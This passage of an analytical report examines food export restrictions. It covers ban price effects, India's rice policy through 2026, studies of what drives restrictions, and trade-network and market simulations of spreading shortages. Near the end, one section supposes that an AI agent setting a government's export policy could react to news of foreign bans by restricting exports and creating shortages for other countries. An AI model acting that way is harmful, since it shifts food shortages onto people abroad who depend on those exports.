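| Soybean oil | 14% | None among the five largest exporters |
| Rice | 12.3% | India, 33% |
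| Wheat | 9% | Russia, 17.5% |
| Citrus fruit | 8.9% | Turkey, 13.5% |
| Maize | 6.1% | None among the five largest exporters |

For each country with a ban, the calculation multiplies the exports its customers would lose by an elasticity, which converts a change in quantity into a change in price. Soybean oil ranks highest in the table, even though only small exporters banned its export, because buyers have trouble doing without it.

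The World Bank describes these figures as a lower bound because they leave out quotas, licences, import tariff cuts and any further restrictions that the first ones provoke. But they also assume that a ban stops all of a country's exports, which often does not happen. Russia, for instance, kept selling wheat to the Middle East and Africa under a quota. The rice figure is the least reliable because India did not start restricting rice exports until September 2022. It is better read as an estimate of what a complete Indian ban would do.

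Mamun and Laborde cite a much larger effect for wheat. They say a 2022 study by Will Martin and Nicholas Minot showed that export restrictions "almost doubled world wheat prices". Wheat prices did not rise that much in total, so the statement only makes sense if the restrictions almost doubled the price *increase*. That would mean a feedback gain of about 0.5, the same as the long-run estimate for wheat and rice.

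On this reading, the two estimates are not very different. If half of the one-third increase between February and May 2022 came from insulation, the price in May was about 15% higher than it would have been otherwise (1.34/1.17). The World Bank's 9% covers only bans, while the other estimate covers all the ways governments kept the world price from reaching consumers.

### What the coverage figures measure

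Published figures on how widely governments restricted food trade measure different things. IFPRI's weekly series gives the share of traded calories under restriction. Wheat, rice and vegetable oil dominate it because they contain many calories for their price, while coffee and beef hardly count. The World Bank's *Why open markets matter for global food system resilience* reports that restrictions covered 11% of pre-pandemic food trade in 2022, compared with 3% before the pandemic. Giordani and colleagues' figures for 2008–10, nearly 35% for rice and 14% for wheat, each refer to trade in a single product. The 35% and 11% figures therefore do not show that restrictions were three times as widespread in 2008 as in 2022.

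Counts of countries are also hard to compare. In the earlier Food Security Portal article, the number of countries restricting exports rises from 16 in 2007–08 to 28 in 2022, but in Mamun and Laborde's later count it rises only from 33 to 38. The World Bank found 34 countries with restrictions by June 2022, fewer than the 36 it cites for the 2008–12 crisis. These sources cover different periods and products, and some include fertilizer. The trend within a single source can be informative, but the three together do not establish whether restrictions were more widespread in 2022 than in the earlier crisis.

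None of these measures shows how much trade stopped. A country that requires export licences but grants them to every applicant can count the same as a country that bans exports.

### India's rice restrictions, 2022–25

India supplies more than a third of the world's rice exports, so its next steps tested whether the events of 2007–08 could happen again. In September 2022, after poor rains, it banned exports of broken rice, which buyers use for animal feed and as cheap food, and put a 20% export duty on several other types. On 20 July 2023 it banned exports of ordinary white rice. A month later it added a 20% export duty on parboiled rice, which is steamed before husking, and a minimum export price for basmati.

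Indian food price inflation had reached 11.5% in mid-2023, according to Mamun and Laborde. A national election was due the next spring, and forecasters expected El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that tends to weaken the monsoon. The trigger, rising food prices before an election, therefore resembled that of 2007.

The market's reaction was much milder. The Thai price rose from about $510 a tonne in June 2023 to about $660 in January 2024, the highest since 2008 but an increase of less than a third. A few minor exporters, including Russia and the United Arab Emirates, also banned rice exports, but Thailand, Vietnam and Pakistan, the largest exporters after India, continued to sell. India still exported parboiled and basmati rice, and supplied white rice to some governments that asked for it. Importers, especially Indonesia, bought heavily, but none repeated the huge public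 auctions with which the Philippines had pushed up the price in 2008.

The feedback formula gives a rough estimate of how much one government can amplify a price rise. India eats about a fifth of the world's rice. If its government shields consumers and farmers from an entire price rise, and they would otherwise respond to price as much as people elsewhere do, g is 0.2 and the rise becomes 1.25 times as large (1/0.8). That is considerable for one country, but well below the factor of 1.8 that corresponds to the estimated gain of 0.45 in 2008. A larger effect requires other governments to shield their markets too.

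India reopened white rice exports in September 2024 with a minimum price, which it abolished in October. It also removed its export duties on other types of rice. Its state warehouses were full by then. India lifted its restrictions on broken rice exports in March 2025, according to EconoTimes' *PTI Reports IREF Warning Over Possible Indian Broken Rice Export Curbs* (2026). Thai rice fell to about $374 a tonne by September 2025, well below its level before the white rice ban.

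### What leads governments to restrict exports

Giordani and colleagues found that governments respond to each other's restrictions. Mamun and Laborde examined whether governments pay more attention to the world price of a product or to inflation at home. They used monthly data from 2007 to 2023 on countries that had restricted food exports at least once. Restrictions applied in 6.4% of all combinations of country, product and month, with higher rates for wheat (10.8%) and rice (10.2%).

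Their method is a probit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. In simplified form,

probability of a restriction = Φ(a + b × P + c × F + other factors)

P is the change in the world price of the product over the past 3 or 12 months, and F is inflation in the country, both as of the previous month. The function Φ converts any total into a probability between 0 and 1. The other factors include income, population density, rainfall, the quality of government, and a constant for each country and each product. The constants account for permanent differences, such as India's greater readiness to restrict exports.

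Domestic inflation predicted restrictions far better than world prices did. When food inflation was one standard deviation (22.9 percentage points) higher, the probability of a restriction was about 5 percentage points higher, a large difference given the average probability of 6.4%. The corresponding difference was 3.5 points for general inflation, but only 0.2 points for the world price over 3 months and 0.5 points over 12 months.

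Few countries ever have food inflation that far above the average. For a more ordinary increase of 5 percentage points, the same estimate implies a probability about 1 percentage point higher. That difference adds up across many countries, but it is too small to predict what a particular government will do next month.

The comparison probably understates the role of the world price. A higher world price raises food inflation at home, so part of its influence is attributed to F. The price data are also noisy. Mamun and Laborde calculate prices by dividing the value of recorded trade by its quantity, so prices appear to change whenever the mix of grades or buyers does. In their data, wheat became 12.7% more expensive over an average three-month period, but only 15.1% more expensive over an average year. Such noise normally makes an estimated effect look smaller than it is.

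Mamun and Laborde acknowledge that causation between food inflation and export bans runs both ways, because a ban lowers food prices at home. They repeated the analysis with general inflation, where this is less of a problem, and still found a clear effect.

The ranking of the two predictors also depends on which other variables the model includes. In the earlier version that Food Security Portal describes, food inflation was dominant when the model contained only prices. Once the model also included income, population density and dependence on trade, food inflation stopped being a key driver and the world price became one. The later study has more data and finds the opposite, but the ranking still needs confirmation because it can reverse in this way.

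A country's share of world exports made no clear difference to its chance of imposing a restriction, although the study's abstract says it raises that chance. Giordani and colleagues had found that large exporters accounted for most of the tendency to follow other governments in restricting exports. Both findings can be true, since a large exporter may restrict no more often overall and still react more strongly when others do.

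Mamun and Laborde's model leaves out other governments' restrictions, so it can't show whether one ban leads to another. It does suggest how a ban spreads. If governments watch prices at home, a foreign ban affects them mainly once foreign buyers bid up those prices. That may never happen in a country with a good harvest and full warehouses.

### Wheat and rice in 2026

The shocks of 2026 began with energy and shipping. War in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carries much of the world's trade in oil, gas and fertilizer. FAO reported in November that world production of nitrogen fertilizer would fall in 2026. Fertilizer was least affordable relative to crop prices between April and June. Farmers who use less fertilizer have smaller harvests months later, so much of the effect on food has yet to appear. In early December, FAO found that high costs were discouraging wheat planting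 among major producers outside South Asia, and that South Africa's maize area could shrink by about 10%.

Cascades can also occur in fertilizer markets. In 2022, according to the World Bank, many exporters restricted fertilizer sales while importing countries removed trade barriers and competed for the remaining supply. Both moves raised prices, and fertilizer trade took longer to recover than food trade.

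Business Standard's *Govt lifts ban on wheat exports* (2026) reported that Russian and Ukrainian attacks on ships and ports in the Black Sea pushed Chicago wheat futures to a two-year high in August. India still ended its 2022 wheat export ban on 24 August, after allowing limited shipments in February. High world prices give a government a reason to keep wheat at home, so India's decision suggests that governments do not restrict exports mainly in response to the world price.

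The harvest had reached a record 120.6 million tonnes. Sanjeev Chopra, the official in charge of India's food department, said that domestic prices were depressed and that exports would raise them and encourage farmers to plant, according to Xinhua's *India lifts 4-year-long ban on wheat exports* (2026). His reasoning matches Mamun and Laborde's finding that domestic conditions matter more.

At the start of 2026, FAO expected world cereal stocks to reach their highest level relative to use since 2001. FAO's *World Food Situation* later forecast a slightly higher ratio, 32.4%, for 2026/27. But the increase comes largely from wheat piling up in Russia and Ukraine because the war keeps exporters from shipping it, so importers gain little. The same forecast has world wheat trade falling by 8.6%.

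Rice has the weaker outlook. In July, US forecasters estimated a 97% chance that El Niño would persist into early 2027 and an 81% chance that it would become very strong in the last quarter of 2026. Open Magazine's *El Niño Threatens the World's Rice Bowl* reports these odds and projections from the data company S&P Global, citing the Indian Rice Exporters' Federation for both. World production would fall by 9 million tonnes to 536.4 million, and imports would rise by nearly 4 million to 59.7 million as countries tried to secure supplies. Stocks would still equal 36% of annual use, twice the 18% of 2007.

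In October, the head of Thailand's commerce ministry said the Philippines and Malaysia had been buying more rice to build up stocks against El Niño. Xinhua's *Thailand's rice exports fall 19 pct in first 9 months* (2026) reports his remarks and an average Thai price of $482 a tonne in September, 29% more than a year earlier. Thailand still exported 19% less rice in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, mainly because the war had cut off most shipments to Iraq, so importers were not yet competing for every available tonne.

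Prices have diverged since then. FAO's cereal index fell 2.8% in November, but its rice index rose 4.8%, which FAO attributes to renewed demand from some Asian importers. Maximo Torero, FAO's chief economist, called the outlook relatively encouraging for maize and, to some extent, wheat, but not for rice.

### The Indian debate over new rice restrictions

India's monsoon brought nearly 13% less rain than normal, and industry officials expect the largest fall in its rice harvest in almost twenty years, according to Reuters' *India doubles rice sale target as price concerns loom* (2026). The government first restricted domestic use, capping ethanol made from state rice at 3.24 billion litres over three quarters, as Hindustan Times' *After curbs on sugarcane, government restricts use of rice for ethanol* (2026) reported.

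On 6 November the government doubled the amount of state rice it plans to sell to private traders this financial year, to 5 million tonnes. It also let five southern states limit private stocks until the end of January. Traders, shops and mills nationwide must declare their rice stocks every Friday, according to Prokerala's *Govt tightens oversight on rice stocks* (2026).

Selling rice from reserves and restricting exports both lower the price at home, but reserve sales add to total supply and leave more rice for foreign buyers, while export restrictions leave them less. India could choose to sell from reserves because its state reserves were large.

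Domestic prices kept rising anyway. A cheap grade of white rice cost 33 rupees a kilogram in late November, 17% more than a month earlier, according to Free Press Journal's *India’s Rice Exporters Dodge Immediate Restrictions*. The exporters' federation called reports of imminent restrictions premature and expected none for the next month, but warned that ministers could review the policy if the increases continued.

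Two Hindi newspapers reported that the government was considering a duty on rice. Amar Ujala (2026) reported a duty of up to 30% on all non-basmati rice, with a decision possible in December. Jagran (2026) described a narrower plan for a 20% duty on broken rice and some premium types.

Rumours like these affect trade before any official decision. The federation advised its members to write contracts that make foreign buyers pay any new duty, to hold no more rice than they have orders for, and to be careful with long-term fixed-price contracts. Buyers who would have to pay a new duty have a reason to ship early. Exporters also have a reason to hold less stock, which would put more rice on the market now and leave less for later.

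### Severe and mild episodes

The table adds the rice crisis of 2007–08 for comparison. Stocks are world stocks as a share of annual use.

| Episode | Stocks | Coverage | Speed | Price effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice, 2007–08 | 18% | Nearly 35% of rice trade (2008–10) | About seven months from India's first ban to the peak price | Price tripled; policy caused about 45% of the rise from 2005 to 2008 |
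| Wheat, 2010–11 | About 30% | 13 countries, mainly Russia and Ukraine for wheat | Price peaked six months after Russia's ban | Price more than doubled; Russia's ban added about 4% |
| Pandemic, 2020 | More than a third | 23 countries | Nine weeks to widest coverage, sharp drop seven weeks later | Rice up by a quarter for a short time; food prices in general fell |
| War in Ukraine, 2022 | About a third for wheat | 11% of food trade | 34 countries by early June | Wheat up by a third; bans added an estimated 9% |
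| India's rice restrictions, 2022–25 | About a third | One country with over a third of rice exports, some types still allowed | Price peaked six months after the white rice ban | Up by less than a third, then below the starting level |
| Rice, 2026 (to early December) | 36% (forecast) | No new Indian restriction by late November | Importers buying ahead | Thai price up 29% in the year to September, cause not separated |

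Low stocks are the clearest feature of the severe episode. In 2007, rice stocks relative to use were half what they were in any of the later rice episodes. When reserves are large, a government can sell from them, as India did in November 2026, instead of banning exports, and importers have less reason to panic.

World grain stocks can be a misleading guide for importers, who depend on how much exporters are able and willing to ship. More than half of the world's wheat and rice stocks are in China, which exports little of either, and in 2026 much of the additional wheat is stuck in Russia and Ukraine. Wheat stocks also looked ample in 2022, yet the price rose by a third within three months.

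The behaviour of other large traders mattered at least as much. In 2008 Vietnam and the Philippines added to the effect of India's ban. In 2023 India restricted a larger share of the world's rice exports than it had in 2007, but its main competitors kept exporting and the price rose by less than a third. The number of countries restricting exports is a poor guide to the effect on the world market. The 2022 wave involved the most countries, but many were small exporters whose bans hardly affected that market.

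How long export restrictions last depends mostly on domestic conditions. Indonesia lifted its ban within weeks because it hurt the country's own farmers. India restricted wheat exports for four years, until a record harvest made low domestic prices the bigger problem. The world wheat price had fallen long before India reopened exports, and was rising again when it did.

There are too few episodes to separate the effect of stocks from that of other governments' choices, and the two are connected because ample stocks make it easier for governments to keep trade open. In late 2026, rice stocks are large, as in the milder episodes, but importers are buying ahead, as they did in the severe one.

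## Trade-network models of spreading shortages

There have been too few waves of export bans to separate their causes, so researchers simulate shortages using records of actual trade, which lets them change one factor at a time. Most of these simulations track amounts of grain rather than prices, so they show which countries run short of food after a harvest fails, but not how much food prices rise.

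These models represent trade as a *trade network*. Each country is a node, and each link represents what one country shipped to another in a year. Links run from seller to buyer and are weighted by tonnes, dollars or calories. Li, Wu and Tu (2026), in *The Global Food Trade Network as a Complex Adaptive System*, point out that the choice of weight changes which countries look important. Ukraine and Argentina rank higher by calories than by money because they sell huge amounts of cheap grain, while the Netherlands and Germany, which export processed food, rank lower.

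### The cascade model

Rebekka Burkholz and Frank Schweitzer built their model in *International crop trade networks* from FAO data on maize, rice, soy and wheat. The data cover 176 countries from 1992 to 2013, and each crop has its own network for each year. A country's demand is whatever it kept that year:

demand = production + imports − exports

The model has no stocks and no prices, and demand stays fixed. A simulated cascade runs as follows:

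1. One country loses part of its supply. Its deficit equals the loss.
2. It cuts its exports by the size of the deficit, or stops them altogether if it exports less than that.
3. Its buyers share the cut in proportion to what they bought. If exports fall by 30%, every buyer receives 30% less.
4. Each buyer now has a deficit of its own and cuts its exports by the same rule.
5. The cascade stops when no country with a deficit has any exports left to cut.

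In symbols, step 2 is

exports(t+1) = exports(t) − min{deficit(t), exports(t)}

where t counts the rounds. A round has no fixed length, but the whole cascade has to fit within a year, before farmers can grow more.

In an example with three countries, A harvests 40 units of grain, uses 30 and sends 10 to B. B grows none, uses 4 and sends the other 6 to C, which also grows none. Then A loses 8 units of its harvest.

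| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | 30 | 4 | 6 | 40 |
| Loss of harvest or imports | 8 | 8 | 6 | |
| Cut in exports | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Shortage that remains | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

A passes its whole loss of 8 units on to B. B exports only 6 units, so it passes on 6 and absorbs the other 2. C exports nothing, so it absorbs all 6. The world is still short of 8 units, as it was before anyone restricted exports, but trade has fallen by 14 units and three quarters of the loss has moved to C.

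The total deficit would stay the same in a network of any size. One country's exports are another's imports, so trade cancels out when the deficits are added up, and only the original loss remains. The fall in trade is larger than the loss because most of the missing grain would have crossed two borders.

Export cuts move a shortage from one country to another, which is different from enlarging a price rise. If all three countries shared the loss in proportion to their use, each would use a fifth less. Under the export cuts, A uses as much as before, B loses half its grain and C loses everything. In a real market, B and C would bid against each other for what was left, and the price would rise further than under an equal split because, as in the feedback formula, fewer people would be adjusting to the same shortage. The cascade model identifies those people, but it has no price, so it cannot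 produce a value for g. The 14-unit fall in trade after an 8-unit loss is therefore not a multiplier of 1.75.

### Results by crop

Burkholz and Schweitzer ran the model with each country in turn as the origin of the shock, and set the size of the shock in two ways. An equal shock removes the same amount whichever country it starts in, normally a quarter of an average country's production. A proportional shock removes a quarter of the country's own production or demand, whichever is larger. Changes that large are realistic, since they made up more than 5% of the yearly changes in the data.

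| Crop | Share of the five largest producers, 2013 | Where the losses end up |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | 71% | US losses reach many South American countries; Brazilian losses mostly reach Asia, and also Africa |
| Rice | 79% | Indian and Thai losses matter most, particularly for Africa; US losses reach Japan and Korea |
| Soy | 89% | Losses in the United States, Brazil and Argentina fall mainly on China |
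| Wheat | 52% | Losses in European countries spread worldwide, because many of them import, process and re-export |

The damage is not proportional to the size of the shock. When the United States loses a quarter of its maize, Mexico runs short. Under the smaller equal shock, Mexico is unaffected, while Japan still has a large deficit. A country that exports some of the crop can cover a small loss by cutting those exports, but can cover only part of a larger one.

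Burkholz and Schweitzer conclude that rice is especially prone to cascades, and two features of its trade network are consistent with this. It has the most links of the four networks, so each export cut reaches many buyers. It also carries only about 4% of the world's rice, compared with 34% for soy. If a country that grows 100 tonnes of rice and exports 4 loses a quarter of its harvest, its deficit is more than six times its exports, and under the rule it stops exporting completely. After the same loss, a country that exports 34 of its 100 tonnes of soy would still export 9. Ordinary harvest losses are therefore large enough to shut down much of the rice trade, even though most of the shortfall stays in the producing country.

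The 4% is lower than the 7% usually given for rice, probably in part because Burkholz and Schweitzer use the smaller number when the buyer and seller report different amounts. The same pattern appears in 2023 data from *Import dependence and per capita production are main determinants* (Zhu, Rulli and Zhou, 2026). Rice again has the most links, and the data imply that about 5% of rice and 43% of soy crossed a border.

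All four networks became denser between 1992 and 2013. More links give a cascade more paths to follow, and Burkholz and Schweitzer argue that this has made the system more fragile. But the added links also spread a given loss over more countries, so each has less to absorb.

### Reserves and other suppliers

In the cascade model, a country that loses imports can only cut its own exports, since it has no grain in store and never looks for another seller. Zhu and colleagues add stocks and new import orders, building on a 2016 model by Marchand and colleagues. An economy with a shortfall first draws on its stocks, a fifth of which are available. It then covers a tenth of what is still missing by consuming less. If the remaining shortfall is below 0.001% of its supply, it reduces consumption further; otherwise, it cuts exports and orders more from abroad.

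Because importers can now order more, a shortage also spreads to sellers. If an exporter with a normal harvest fills extra orders, it has less left for itself and may have to use its stocks. Zhu and colleagues added a rule that an economy does not increase its exports once it has started drawing on its stocks. Countries with reserves therefore put their own needs first, so fewer of them can replace a lost supplier.

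The simulation cuts each large producer's output in turn, by up to 1% of world production. An economy's robustness score is the average share of its normal supply that it keeps as the loss grows from zero to the maximum. If its supply falls steadily to 90%, for instance, it scores 0.95. Wheat has the highest scores overall and soy the lowest. Production per person and dependence on imports explain more of the differences between economies than any other factors. Small importers such as Bahrain, Fiji and the Maldives are at the bottom of the combined ranking.

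North Korea ranks at the top because the score measures exposure to harvest failures abroad, and a country that hardly trades has little exposure, whether or not its people have enough to eat. The score leaves out that North Korea also has nobody to turn to when its own harvest fails.

Zhu and colleagues then gave economies that depend heavily on imports either larger available reserves or different trade links. Both changes made only a modest difference overall. Both helped with wheat. For rice, the new links helped more than the reserves did, but for maize and soy they did little or made things worse.

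### Switching to another crop

People who cannot get rice can eat wheat, which protects them but spreads the shortage to the wheat market. *Conditional effects of cross-product substitution on systemic risk* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) models this with layered trade networks, one for each crop, connected by substitution within each country.

The model has three modules. One sets the harvest loss, the next spreads it, and the last records how much less each country consumes. The middle module repeats four responses in a fixed order:

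1. The country releases reserves, up to half of what it holds.
2. It replaces part of the missing crop with another crop.
3. It cuts exports of the missing crop and imports more of it, except from countries whose available reserves have run out.
4. It consumes less.

A country whose shortfall is below 0.001% of its current supply goes straight to the last step. This absorption threshold keeps the simulation from passing trivial amounts around forever, and the simulation normally finishes within 20 rounds.

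Guo and colleagues applied the model to three losses based on real events, assuming that countries shift a fifth of any shortage that reserves do not cover to the other crop. The percentages compare the result with a simulation without substitution:

| Simulated loss | Substitute | Reduction in the average shortage | Reduction in inequality between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of India's rice production | Wheat | 23.06% | 12.10% |
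| 40% of Ukraine's wheat production | Rice | 54.40% | 58.50% |
| 21% of US maize production | Wheat | 25.44% | 21.10% |

The model calculates each country's shortage as a percentage of its normal consumption and then averages the percentages, so the Maldives count as much as China. A 54% reduction in this average therefore does not mean that substitution replaced 54% of the lost wheat. Substitution adds no food, since the falls in reserves and consumption across all countries and crops add up to the original loss. The improvement must therefore come from using more reserves, or from moving shortages to countries that eat more grain, where the same tonnage is a smaller percentage.

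The averages don't show how much countries differ. The United Arab Emirates and the Maldives both depend on India for at least 80% of their rice supply. The Emirates have wheat reserves and can buy from several wheat exporters, so substitution helps them a great deal. The Maldives have too little wheat in reserve and depend heavily on India for more. Substitution makes their shortage worse. Laos grows most of its own rice but imports its wheat, and it has a shortage only because other countries switch to wheat.

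Replacing wheat with rice can make shortages worse, because the rice market has little surplus. In tests on 2017 data, Guo and colleagues cut each country's wheat harvest by the same share, one country at a time. When the cut was 50% to 80% and countries shifted at least half of the shortage to rice, both the average shortage and inequality increased. Splitting the demand between rice and maize worked better, as long as maize took the larger part.

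### Responses estimated from past shortages

Guo and colleagues assume the release of half the reserves and the shift of a fifth to another crop, and they apply both assumptions to every country. In *Adaptive Shock Compensation in the Multi-layer Network of Global Food Production* (2025, first released in 2024), Baum, Laber and colleagues instead estimated how individual countries respond. They searched records of 123 products in 192 countries for years when a country's supply of a product fell by at least 26% and at least 1,000 tonnes, and the drop stood out from the supply's usual fluctuations. They found more than 2,300 such shortages.

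Countries mostly reacted to shortages by buying more from their existing suppliers. They found new trade partners much less often, which is plausible given the cost of arranging transport, inspections and contracts. The most influential links tend to connect neighbours or large economies, such as the Netherlands with Germany and China with the United States. Substitution was weak, with a rice shortage typically raising wheat imports by about 13%.

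The model also treats food as an input to other food. In each round, countries turn some products into others, trade, and decide how much to export, process or consume. A loss of maize can thus later cause a loss of livestock. If a country's losses are large, the estimated responses change its trade and production, but only twice in a simulation. The model does not include food stocks.

Baum and colleagues simulated the complete loss of India's rice with and without these responses. The responses saved only about 1% of the rice that the world would otherwise have lost, but they shifted some of the losses from more developed to less developed countries. Countries that score above 0.8 on the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, lost 14.2% less than without the responses. Countries below 0.6 lost 4.8% more (the paper's abstract gives 5.8%). The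 United Arab Emirates found additional rice in Vietnam and Thailand, but Djibouti, which relied on India almost as heavily, found no new supplier. Responses to a loss of Ukrainian wheat worked much better, and nearly every affected country ended up with more wheat than it would have had without them.

Two losses at once can do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, because countries turn to the same remaining suppliers. The effects of the Indian and Ukrainian losses simply added up without the responses, but with them the world lost an extra 14 kg of food products per person, although slightly more rice and wheat was available than the separate results would suggest. In 1,000 random pairs of losses, the average extra loss was 5 kg. The worst case was a joint loss of Brazilian and American soy, which removed an additional 1,717 kg per person, or 12% of all available products.

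The model counts a crop and then the products made from it, so one missing tonne of soy can appear several times in these weights. If 1,717 kg is 12%, the total is about 14 tonnes per person a year, far more than anyone eats. The percentage is more informative than the kilograms, but it is not a percentage of people's diets.

The two studies' results for India, a 23% improvement in one and 1% in the other, are not directly comparable, because Guo and colleagues average percentages over countries and allow them to use reserves, whereas Baum and colleagues count tonnes of rice and include no reserves. The studies agree on the Emirates and the Maldives but not on Niger, which gains rice in the longer-term responses of Baum and colleagues and has a worse shortage in the short run.

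Both also exaggerate the effect of an Indian export ban because they remove India's entire rice production, which Indians could still eat under a ban. Foreign buyers would lose their imports under either a ban or a harvest failure, but only a harvest failure would force Indians to compete with them for the remaining rice.

### Models with prices and storage

To estimate how much a ban raises prices, a model needs a market. Schewe, Otto and Frieler (2016), in *The role of market fundamentals*, built a simple one for wheat, with a single world price and two stores of grain, one held by producers and one by consumers. From one year to the next,

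producer stock = old stock + harvest − sales

consumer stock = old stock + purchases − consumption

In the model, the price settles where producers want to sell as much as consumers want to buy. Using only yearly harvests and the long-term trend in demand, the model reproduces most of the changes in wheat prices and stocks over 40 years. It matches the recent price peaks more closely when it also includes known export restrictions and importers' buying strategies, which supports the view that policy added to those peaks.

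Falkendal, Otto and colleagues (2021), in *Grain export restrictions during COVID-19 risk food insecurity*, used this model to explore what could go wrong in the pandemic. They assumed moderate harvest losses from drought, lockdowns and locusts, then added year-long export bans by three large exporters of each crop.

| Crop | The three exporters' share of world exports | Price rise from harvest losses | Price rise with export bans |
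|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 34% | About 10% | 70% |
| Maize | 59% | About 7% | 40% |
| Rice | 55% | Less than 5% | 60% |

When importers also built up stocks, the wheat price rose by about 90%. The published figures for maize and rice are 100% and 50%, but they are probably swapped, since extra demand should not reduce the rise in the rice price from 60% to 50%.

Falkendal and colleagues also compared each country's lost supply with its reserves. Many poorer countries in Africa and Asia would lose more than a third of their yearly grain and could not replace it from their own stocks, and richer importers might outbid them for the rest. Prices rose in the simulations even though world stocks were near record levels at the time.

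These are worst cases rather than forecasts, and the actual restrictions of 2020 were far shorter. The results also do not give a feedback gain, because Falkendal and colleagues chose the bans in advance. The bans increased the rise in the wheat price from 10% to 70%, but in the simulation the 10% rise did not cause the bans.

*Understanding agricultural market dynamics in times of crisis* (Kuhla, Kubiczek and Otto, 2025) presents a more detailed model called Agrimate. It divides the world into 28 regions and the year into 24 steps of about two weeks. Each region has a supplier that stores grain and sells it for profit, a purchaser that manages the region's food reserve, and a consumer. These are "agents" in the older sense of simple programmed decision makers, and none of them uses a language model.

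In each step, suppliers receive any new harvest and fill the orders from the step before. If they run short, they serve their own region first and ration foreign buyers in proportion to their orders. They then announce prices and planned sales. Buyers shift their orders towards sellers with low prices and available grain, and spend more on grain if their reserve is below its normal level. Agrimate therefore generates one kind of defensive buying itself, but it takes export restrictions from historical records. A ban removes 95% of a country's exports and a tax removes 50%.

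Given the actual harvests and restrictions from 2006 to 2011, the model follows the monthly wheat price well, including both peaks. It also gets the direction of most yearly changes in world supply and stocks right, except for supply in 2008 and 2011. Kuhla and colleagues then removed the restrictions to measure their effect. Harvest losses alone raised the average price by 13.2% in 2007, and the restrictions, which began late that year, appear to have brought the total to 16.2%. In 2008 the total was 22.5%, with the two causes contributing about equally. The restrictions added 5.6% in 2010 and 12.3% in 2011.

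The 2011 figure is well above the 3.55% from an earlier simulation of Russia's 2010 ban, but Agrimate also includes other countries' restrictions. For 2008, policy accounts for a larger share of the rise in Agrimate than the 29% Martin and Anderson estimated for wheat, but the rise itself is much smaller, partly because Agrimate omits oil, biofuels and other causes.

Agrimate also simulates how a single export ban affects both the exporter and an importer. Russia's restrictions push its domestic price below normal and fill its warehouses. Egypt, which usually gets 28% of its wheat imports from Russia, has to replace almost all of that supply from late 2010 to late 2011. It orders more wheat than usual, receives less and draws down its reserve. Because Egyptian consumers get their wheat from that reserve, the prices they pay rise about 25% less than world market prices, and later.

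### Checks against real crises

| Model | Stocks | Prices | How export cuts arise | Comparison with real events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burkholz and Schweitzer | No | No | Fixed rule | None; yearly data do not show the cascade |
| Guo and colleagues | Yes | No | Fixed rule | Losses based on real events, results compared with other models |
| Baum and colleagues | No | No | Responses estimated from past shortages | Estimated responses tested on separate data |
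| Schewe and colleagues, Falkendal and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Chosen by the researchers or taken from records | 40 years of wheat prices |
| Agrimate | Yes | Yes | Taken from records | Monthly wheat prices and yearly supply and stocks in two crises |

Baum and colleagues split their data in two and compared the responses in the two halves. The correlations were mostly between 0.5 and 0.9, but only 0.2 to 0.4 for substitution. This indicates that countries respond to shortages in fairly consistent ways, but it doesn't show that the model would have predicted which countries ran short in a particular crisis.

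The two models with prices have passed the harder test, but only for how markets respond once the restrictions are known. Neither predicts that a government will restrict exports. The cascade model lets one country's restriction cause another's, but nobody has checked the chains of restrictions it produces against a real crisis, so the spread of restrictions between countries is the step least tested against history.

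The events of 2007 and 2008 suggest that the cascade model has this step partly wrong. Under its rule, a country cuts exports only after losing some of its own harvest or imports. Vietnam stopped taking export orders even though its southern crop was about to set a record, so the model would have shown Vietnam still exporting. It would also miss purchases made out of fear, such as the Philippine auctions.

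In other cases the rule is too strict. It always makes a country with a deficit cut exports as far as it can before its own people consume any less. The country cannot share the loss with its customers, favour an ally or charge a tax instead. India's 2023 export ban, by contrast, made exceptions for some governments.

A model that gives every country the same rule also can't be used to study correlated behaviour, because all countries respond identically from the start. Faster decisions would change nothing in the cascade model or Guo and colleagues' model, where a round has no set length, but they could matter in Agrimate, where each step takes two weeks and stocks run down during that time.

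### The rule an AI agent would replace

If an AI agent decided on exports for a government, its choice would replace the cascade model's term for how much a country cuts exports in each round, min{deficit, exports}. The rest of the model is accounting and would not change. Export cuts would still reduce what buyers receive, and buyers' deficits would still follow from that. If the agent were allowed to choose among buyers, a second decision could replace the equal percentage cut for all of them.

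Suppose the agents in the three-country example pass on only half of any loss and their countries absorb the rest. A loses 8 units, so it cuts exports by 4 and uses 4 less. B then loses 4, cuts exports by 2 and uses 2 less, and C loses 2. The total shortage is still 8 units, but trade falls by 6 units instead of 14, and C keeps two thirds of its grain instead of none.

An agent could also do more damage than the rule. The rule responds only to a country's own deficit, while an agent may see world prices, news of other bans and forecasts of the next harvest. Suppose a fourth country, D, has a normal harvest and buys nothing from A, B or C. Under the rule, D never restricts exports. An agent instructed to protect D's consumers might restrict them as soon as it read about A's ban, and D's customers would then have a shortage that cannot occur in the original model.

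The cascade model could show how such decisions move a shortage through the trade network, but modelling their effect on prices requires a market. In Agrimate, the agent would choose the share of exports to hold back, replacing the share that the government held back historically. Kuhla and colleagues leave it to future work to model restrictions that respond to the market. Adding such restrictions would let researchers measure g directly, by comparing the price rise when agents are allowed to react to each other's restrictions with the rise when they are not.

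## Information sharing, trade rules and reserves against export restrictions

In the cascade model a country cuts exports by a fixed rule, but real governments choose whether to restrict trade, and a choice that suits each of them can leave all of them worse off. Suppose countries A and B each make up half of the world market, and a shortfall would raise the world price 10% if neither restricted trade. A government that restricts trade shields its consumers from three quarters of any rise in the world price. If only A restricts, the feedback gain is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 and the world price rises 16% (10/0.625), of which A's consumers face 4%. If both restrict, consumers in both countries face the same 10% rise as if neither had, as in the earlier case where every country insulates its consumers.

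Restrictions also have costs of their own, such as smuggling, lost foreign customers and farmers who plant less. Assume that a government minds these costs as much as 2 extra points on the domestic price. The table gives each government's total loss, with A's first:

| | B holds back | B restricts |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 16, 6 |
| **A restricts** | 6, 16 | 12, 12 |

A loses 4 points less by restricting, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore restrict and lose 12 points, although they would lose only 10 if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

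More generally, if the shortfall alone would raise the price by P percent and a restriction costs c points, restricting pays when

0.6P > c

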